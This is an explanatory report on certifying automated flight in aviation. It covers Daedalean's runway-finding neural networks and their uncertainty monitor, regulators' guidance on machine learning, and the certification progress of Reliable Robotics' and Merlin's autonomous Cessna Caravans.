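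Daedalean's own monitor rejects an image when the four networks' combined uncertainty is too high. It is far from independent, because the networks share a camera, a design and training images, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that they may also share failures. In tests on recorded images, about 1.4% of the cropped images the monitor accepted contained no runway, and it rejected 3.6% of those that did contain one. It would probably be least reliable on unfamiliar runways, where the predicted uncertainty was much too low.

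A similar problem arises when the network looks at the same runway repeatedly, because one burst of glare could make it miss ten frames in a row. The tracking software drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. If the network missed one frame in ten and the misses were independent, the chance of ten straight misses in five minutes would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The real chance could be higher, because ten frames last only 1.7 seconds and errors in measuring the runway stayed correlated for 3 seconds.

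A better monitor would use a different kind of sensor, such as radar, which works through fog, or satellite positioning, which glare doesn't affect. An infrared camera differs less from a visible-light camera, because thick fog weakens infrared light too. Luettig and colleagues similarly conclude that their lamp identifier needs dissimilar, redundant parts when it controls emergency lighting. Even with a different sensor, the developer still has to examine what the monitor and the vision system have in common, including the runway database.

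Narrowing the operating domain also helps. If the system may not operate in fog or towards a low sun, it less often meets the conditions most likely to make both parts fail. Software can check the sun's position without the camera, by calculating it from the date, time and location. Visibility is harder to check at a small airfield without weather reports. These limits also mean that the aircraft can land less often. A pilotless aircraft caught by unexpected fog has to land elsewhere, and near a remote airfield there may be nowhere else within reach.

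### Guidance from EASA, SAE and EUROCAE, and the FAA

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning, a concept paper, in April 2021. It covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and used Daedalean's landing system as an example. EASA offered it to help with preparing applications until rules and accepted means of compliance were available, so meeting its objectives does not by itself show compliance. A second issue extends the guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI share a task. Luettig and colleagues applied the guidance to their lamp identifier in 2024. They found that it lacked detail on how to satisfy its objectives, and that many of them did not apply because they assume a human user.

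EASA also gains experience through partnership contracts like the one with Daedalean. Pagetti and colleagues list a 2025 contract with Boeing on detecting obstacles during taxiing, but give no results.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is intended to provide the detailed process. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers both aircraft and air traffic systems, but only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to level C. An advisory landing aid might qualify, but a system that lands an aircraft without a pilot would not, even on an aircraft in the Caravan's class. A later issue is supposed to add other kinds of machine learning.

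The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a report of supporting information. Once published, the standard would become an accepted means of compliance only if regulators recognised it, as they have DO-178C.

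The FAA has preferred to work with applicants first and write guidance later. Its AI roadmap is a plan for that work and contains no requirements for applicants to meet. The agency has also supported the Overarching Properties, a framework for arguing that a new method is good enough. An applicant has to show that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system does it under foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. Applicants can propose their own evidence, but the developer of a runway finder still has the difficulty of defining a runway.

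### PilotEye's application

Daedalean's traffic detector, PilotEye, is a practical test of these proposals. It uses cameras and neural networks to warn pilots about other aircraft, including gliders and drones that transmit no position. Avidyne, its American partner, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate (STC) in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the project at the same time, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Avidyne's head later told Aerospace Testing International that the company aimed to certify the system within the year, but that its novelty put that target at risk.

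The project took much longer. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in the second half of 2025 that it had passed two of the four SOI reviews, with the third starting that summer. PilotEye had therefore passed the reviews for planning and development, but not verification. At that point no regulator had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

ASDNews (2025) reported in December that Destinus, a drone manufacturer, had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and would speed up its defence work, including seekers for interceptors. Destinus (2026) said that civil aviation work would continue. It is unclear whether PilotEye has since passed its third review.

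## Reliable Robotics and Merlin Labs: keeping machine learning out of flight control

Two American companies are each trying to certify an automated Cessna Caravan without using neural networks for flight control. Reliable Robotics, founded in California in 2017, uses no machine learning on the aircraft. Merlin Labs, a Boston company that is now part of the listed firm Merlin, Inc., uses machine learning to understand air traffic controllers and conventional software to fly the aircraft. Neither company has yet received the supplemental type certificate (STC) it is seeking.

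### Reliable's autopilot

Reliable designed its autopilot to stay engaged from engine start to shutdown, including taxiing, take-off and landing. Robert Rose, the company's chief executive, told NBAA, a US business aviation association, that the autopilot keeps the aircraft within its flight limits and rejects any flight plan that would run into terrain. An operator on the ground supervises the flight and makes the radio calls, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit*. Air traffic controllers should be able to use ordinary voice procedures with this operator, much as they would with a pilot on board.

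The company adapted most of the other functions from equipment and standards that the FAA already knew. Rose went through them in The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, a podcast interview apparently from early 2026.

| Task | Existing basis | What Reliable changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Airliner rules for automatic landing in near-zero visibility (Category III) | Applied them to a smaller aircraft, without an ILS |
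| Take-off | The landing standards, roughly in reverse, and published departure procedures | Made minor adjustments |
| Taxiing | The accuracy and integrity requirements for landing | Proposed a limit on straying from the yellow taxiway line |
| Avoiding other aircraft | RTCA's DO-365 and DO-366, and the FAA's ACAS X algorithms | Worked with RTCA on versions for lower, slower aircraft |

Rose says the FAA agreed to a landing standard with zero visibility and a decision height of zero. Decision height is the height at which a pilot must either see the runway or climb away. He argues that this settles much of the question of removing the pilot, because if the standard assumes that nobody can see the runway, it makes little difference whether a pilot is there to look for it.

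Such a landing needs high-integrity navigation, which means the equipment must almost never give a wrong position without a warning. Reliable does not name the sensors in its announcements, but without a camera or an ILS the position almost certainly comes mainly from satellites, backed up by inertial sensors. Satellite landing systems typically calculate a protection level with each position, which is a distance that the true error should exceed only with a tiny, specified probability. If the protection level exceeds a fixed limit, the system withdraws its guidance. Engineers can calculate this bound from well-studied errors in the satellites, the receiver and the atmosphere, whereas the uncertainty estimates from Daedalean's vision networks had no such basis.

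Reliable needed a substitute for the pilot's legal duty to see and avoid other aircraft. DO-365 sets minimum performance for a complete detect-and-avoid system, and DO-366 does the same for its radar. RTCA wrote the first versions mainly for fast aircraft above 18,000 feet, and Rose considered them excessive for a Caravan. He puts the highest closing speed a Caravan would face at about 500 knots, so a minute's warning requires detection at about 15 kilometres. At 1,000 knots the radar would have to detect aircraft twice as far away, which takes 16 times the transmitted power if nothing else changes, because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance.

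The radar supplies data to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance algorithms that the FAA developed. Earlier airliner systems followed rules that engineers had written by hand. For ACAS X, engineers modelled how two aircraft might move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards through the model to find the action with the lowest penalty in each situation, and stored the results in a large table that the software consults in flight. Like the weights of a trained network, the table's numbers were not written by hand. But the table's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as relative height and time to closest approach, and engineers can recompute any entry from the stated model and penalties.

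### Rose's case for leaving out AI

"We don't use AI on the airplane," Rose told NBAA in an article published between May 2023 and May 2024. He described the same policy in the later podcast, saying that Reliable had excluded "non-deterministic algorithms or very large neural networks", including networks that process camera images or lidar data. This wording does not rule out a small network, though Rose did not mention one.

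The company considered these methods at first. In its first six months it had a document called Minimum Viable Autonomy, which listed possible technical solutions to each problem, and engineers crossed out entries as they learned more about the rules. Rose's main objection to neural networks is that no standard or precedent exists for showing that training data was collected in compliance with the regulations. He adds that nobody can prove by analysis that such software reaches a required accuracy. These are better reasons than non-determinism, which developers can largely remove by fixing the weights.

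Rose also thinks that many developers misunderstand the FAA's job. He compares the agency to a baseball umpire, who calls balls and strikes but does not coach the players. Applicants have to establish the legal basis for an approval, propose a way of showing compliance and then produce the evidence. They cannot show the FAA an invention and ask what evidence it wants. Rose says that companies in most other industries only produce the evidence, so they are surprised by how long certification takes.

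Reliable's own project supports this up to a point. In July 2023, Reliable Robotics announced that its certification plan used existing regulations for small aircraft and airliners, with no special conditions or exemptions. It found no standard for following the taxiway line, so it proposed one. Detect and avoid fits the argument less well, because Rose's approach avoids waiting for new regulations but Reliable still had to wait for new standards. Reliable and the FAA decided to seek a consensus among RTCA's experts, so a committee had to revise the standards and the FAA had to adopt them. At the time of the podcast, the FAA had put its changes out for public comment but had not issued them.

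Rose found that the FAA's certification requirements depend mainly on an aircraft's weight. Carrying only freight and flying over thinly populated country did not reduce them, though he recalled thinking that they would. Reliable is applying to fly anywhere in the 48 contiguous states and Alaska, because if it had sought approval for particular routes, each new route would have needed another approval.

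### A target that moved to 2028

The FAA agreed to Reliable's certification basis in 2022 and accepted the company's certification plan in June 2023. By early 2024, the FAA and Reliable had used issue papers to agree on the tests and analyses for the navigation and autopilot systems, according to D.O.M. Magazine's *Reliable Robotics Continues Momentum towards Certification of Autonomous Flight System*. Rose said on the podcast that the plans and issue papers for the Caravan were all complete. The FAA had accepted some of the final design data, but the company had hundreds of such submissions to get through.

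In 2023 Reliable Robotics expected to reach the market in 18 to 24 months, or by about mid-2025, according to Revolution.Aero's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics certification plan in full*. By April 2026 it was aiming for certification in 2028, according to Alcock's *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System*. Most of this delay came after the FAA had accepted the certification plan. Rose told the podcast that he wasn't worried about the FAA moving too slowly and that the main risk was his own company's execution. Some parts had failed tests or were no longer available from suppliers, and hiring more people does not speed up every environmental test.

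Rose had told NBAA that the task was to move from a prototype that might fail once in 100 missions to a system that fails once in 100 million hours. The second figure matches the FAA's starting target for catastrophic failures in a Caravan.

Flights in Albuquerque also appear to have started late. Reliable and the city are taking part in a three-year federal programme that collects data on new kinds of aircraft. In June, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) said test operations were expected to start in August. But on 31 August the FAA (2026) described a Louisiana flight by another company, Elroy, as the programme's first with a remotely piloted aircraft.

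*Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Reliable's Caravan flew at Albuquerque's main airport in mid-October. The company said the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously, according to *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026). The FAA did not specify how long it flew or whether a safety pilot was on board. Reliable had already flown a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, so the October flight tested operating at a busy airport more than whether the system works. The company's cargo airline plans to use the programme for autonomous flights to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. The data may help the FAA write future requirements, but the flights do not amount to certification.

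### Merlin's split between language and flying

Merlin's system, Merlin Pilot, has two main parts. The Automated Communication System interprets controllers' spoken instructions and generates replies, while the Flight Control Computer directs the aircraft's path. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* describes how, when a controller assigns a new heading, altitude or speed, the communication system converts the words into a command for the flight computer. Warwick reported in *Merlin’s Autonomous Flight System Completes First Certification Review* that Merlin plans to certify the software under DO-178C and that New Zealand's aviation regulator reviewed those plans first.

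In a Merlin presentation on the regulator's website, Trank (2024) listed automatic control of pitch, roll, yaw and engine power from take-off to touchdown. Motors move the Caravan's existing controls, and the system checks the flaps and trim before take-off.

Understanding radio calls is easier to specify than finding a runway. Controllers use standard phrases, so engineers can usually write down the correct interpretation of an instruction. That interpretation is often a single number, which conventional code can check. For example, the code could reject an altitude below the surrounding hills or a runway that the airport does not have.

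Such checks would not catch a plausible mistake, such as hearing 4,000 feet instead of 5,000. Pilots already guard against these mistakes by reading instructions back so that controllers can correct them. Suppose the software misheard one instruction in 1,000 and controllers missed one in 100 of the wrong readbacks. One error in every 100,000 instructions would then go unnoticed, or about one per 5,000 flights with 20 instructions each. Most of these errors would be harmless, and the terrain and traffic systems could catch some of the others. But at these invented rates, the language software could not meet a target like 10⁻⁸ per hour by itself, so the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate its mistakes. The readback protects the flight only if the software reads back the same value it sends to the flight computer.

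It is less clear whether Merlin uses cameras for flying. Merlin's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes a "comprehensive array of sensor technologies" that assesses the aircraft and its surroundings, but doesn't specify the sensors. It also describes the company's technology as a combination of AI and "traditional high-assurance flight controls". In a June 2024 announcement, Merlin mentioned computer vision as an extra way to check the state of the aircraft while a digital copilot runs through checklists with a human pilot. None of these accounts describes learned perception steering the aircraft or rules it out, and none explains how the Caravan locates the runway.

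### What New Zealand has accepted

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification of Merlin's Caravan, and the FAA takes part so it can later validate the result for the United States. The two regulators approved the certification basis in 2021. Merlin passed SOI 1, the review of its software plans, in May 2023. It announced SOI 2 for the flight control software in October 2025, when about half of that software had been formally evaluated, according to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Toward Certification With New Zealand’s CAA*.

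On 6 August 2026 Merlin (2026) announced that both the Flight Control Computer and the Automated Communication System had reached SOI 3, the verification review. According to AIN, this means the regulator has accepted the test evidence for the two components. More evidence may still follow, because SOI 3 can take place before verification is complete.

Merlin also announced that it had concluded an issue paper on machine-learned language processing. In it, the company and the regulator agreed on how Merlin will show that the learned functions are safe and what evidence it must provide. This is progress, because the lack of an agreed method was Rose's main reason for avoiding neural networks, but it does not mean the regulator has accepted the evidence. Issue papers are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether this one deals with the network's weights directly or relies mostly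 on checks around them.

New Zealand has not approved Merlin's whole system, although the subtitle of the company's announcement refers to a "full flight autonomy system". Merlin still needs to pass SOI 4 and obtain the STC, which also covers the hardware and its installation in the aircraft. The FAA then has to validate the approval before it applies in the United States.

Merlin has flown commercial cargo in New Zealand since 2024 under a separate approval, but AIN (2025) reported that it uses ordinary aircraft on these flights to collect data for developing the system. On 24 August 2026 the company also received a New Zealand design organisation certificate, according to avi-go's *Merlin Receives New Zealand Part 146 Aircraft Design Organization Certificate* (2026). The certificate lets authorised Merlin engineers approve certain design changes themselves, but it does not certify Merlin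 Pilot.

Merlin's schedule has slipped as well. Trank's presentation scheduled the STC for the fourth quarter of 2025. Bruno reported in *Merlin Labs Staffs Up To Go Public In Early 2026* that in late 2025 the company was aiming for 2026. By August 2026 Merlin gave no date for its first STC, and said in its securities filings only that it planned to deploy the first Merlin Pilot, on a military or commercial aircraft, within three years.

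### Costs of flying without sight

An aircraft that relies on satellites to find the runway is vulnerable to jamming. Inertial sensors can take over for a while, but a typical airliner unit drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or half a metre per second. At that average rate, the position would be off by half the width of a 45-metre runway after about 45 seconds, during which a Caravan approaching at 90 knots covers 2 kilometres. The drift over such a short period may be smaller. The aircraft could also climb away instead of landing, but it would then need somewhere else to land. Airbus's Vision Landing is meant to address this weakness, among others.

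The runway's surveyed coordinates must also be right, and they can't show whether a truck is parked on it. Category III landings at large airports rely on controllers and special procedures to keep the runway clear in fog. A remote airfield without a control tower has no one to do this, so Rose's comparison with airliners is weaker there.

Reliable's answer is to use its radar for more of the pilot's visual tasks. Rose says a low-power mode could detect objects on the ground, such as a suitcase that fell off a baggage cart, and that the same radar can scan for bad weather. He was discussing a version for airliners that the company is still developing. Radar cannot read signs or a ground worker's hand signals, so a person or another sensor would have to do that.

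The ground operator is another limitation, because one person can hold only one radio conversation at a time. Merlin's language software would remove this limitation. Rose would prefer to reduce the need for speech by sending clearances as digital messages. He also wants private operators to have access to the FAA's internet-based voice network, and more aircraft to be required to broadcast their positions. All of these changes need cooperation from the FAA or other operators.

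Rose replies that Reliable designed its system for today's airspace and that congestion won't be a problem for at least ten years. Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026) also says the technology requires no changes to existing airports. When asked how fragile the company's assumptions were, Rose said the design had withstood more than seven years of FAA scrutiny, though as an engineer he would never be 100% confident. Merlin's chief technology officer, Tim Burns, says his company is "not building experimental AI" but aviation-grade autonomy.

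### Slow progress without neural networks

Reliable avoided having to certify a neural network, but it still expects certification to take about 11 years from its founding. Merlin's flight control software took about five years to get from an approved basis to SOI 3. PilotEye, which relies on neural networks, passed two reviews within about four years of its application, although its job is much simpler because it only warns a pilot. Machine learning therefore can't be the only reason these projects take so long.

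Much of the work comes from the number of functions the companies are automating and the evidence each one needs. Each approval also covers only one configuration of one aircraft type, so the companies must repeat part of the work for another aircraft. Reliable has built software that links its designs and test results to more than 25,000 pages of regulatory guidance, which Rose hopes will make later aircraft quicker to certify. Installing Merlin's system on an aircraft requires technical data, and sometimes source code, that only the manufacturer holds. Merlin warned investors in August 2026 that a manufacturer that regards it as a competitor could refuse to share them.
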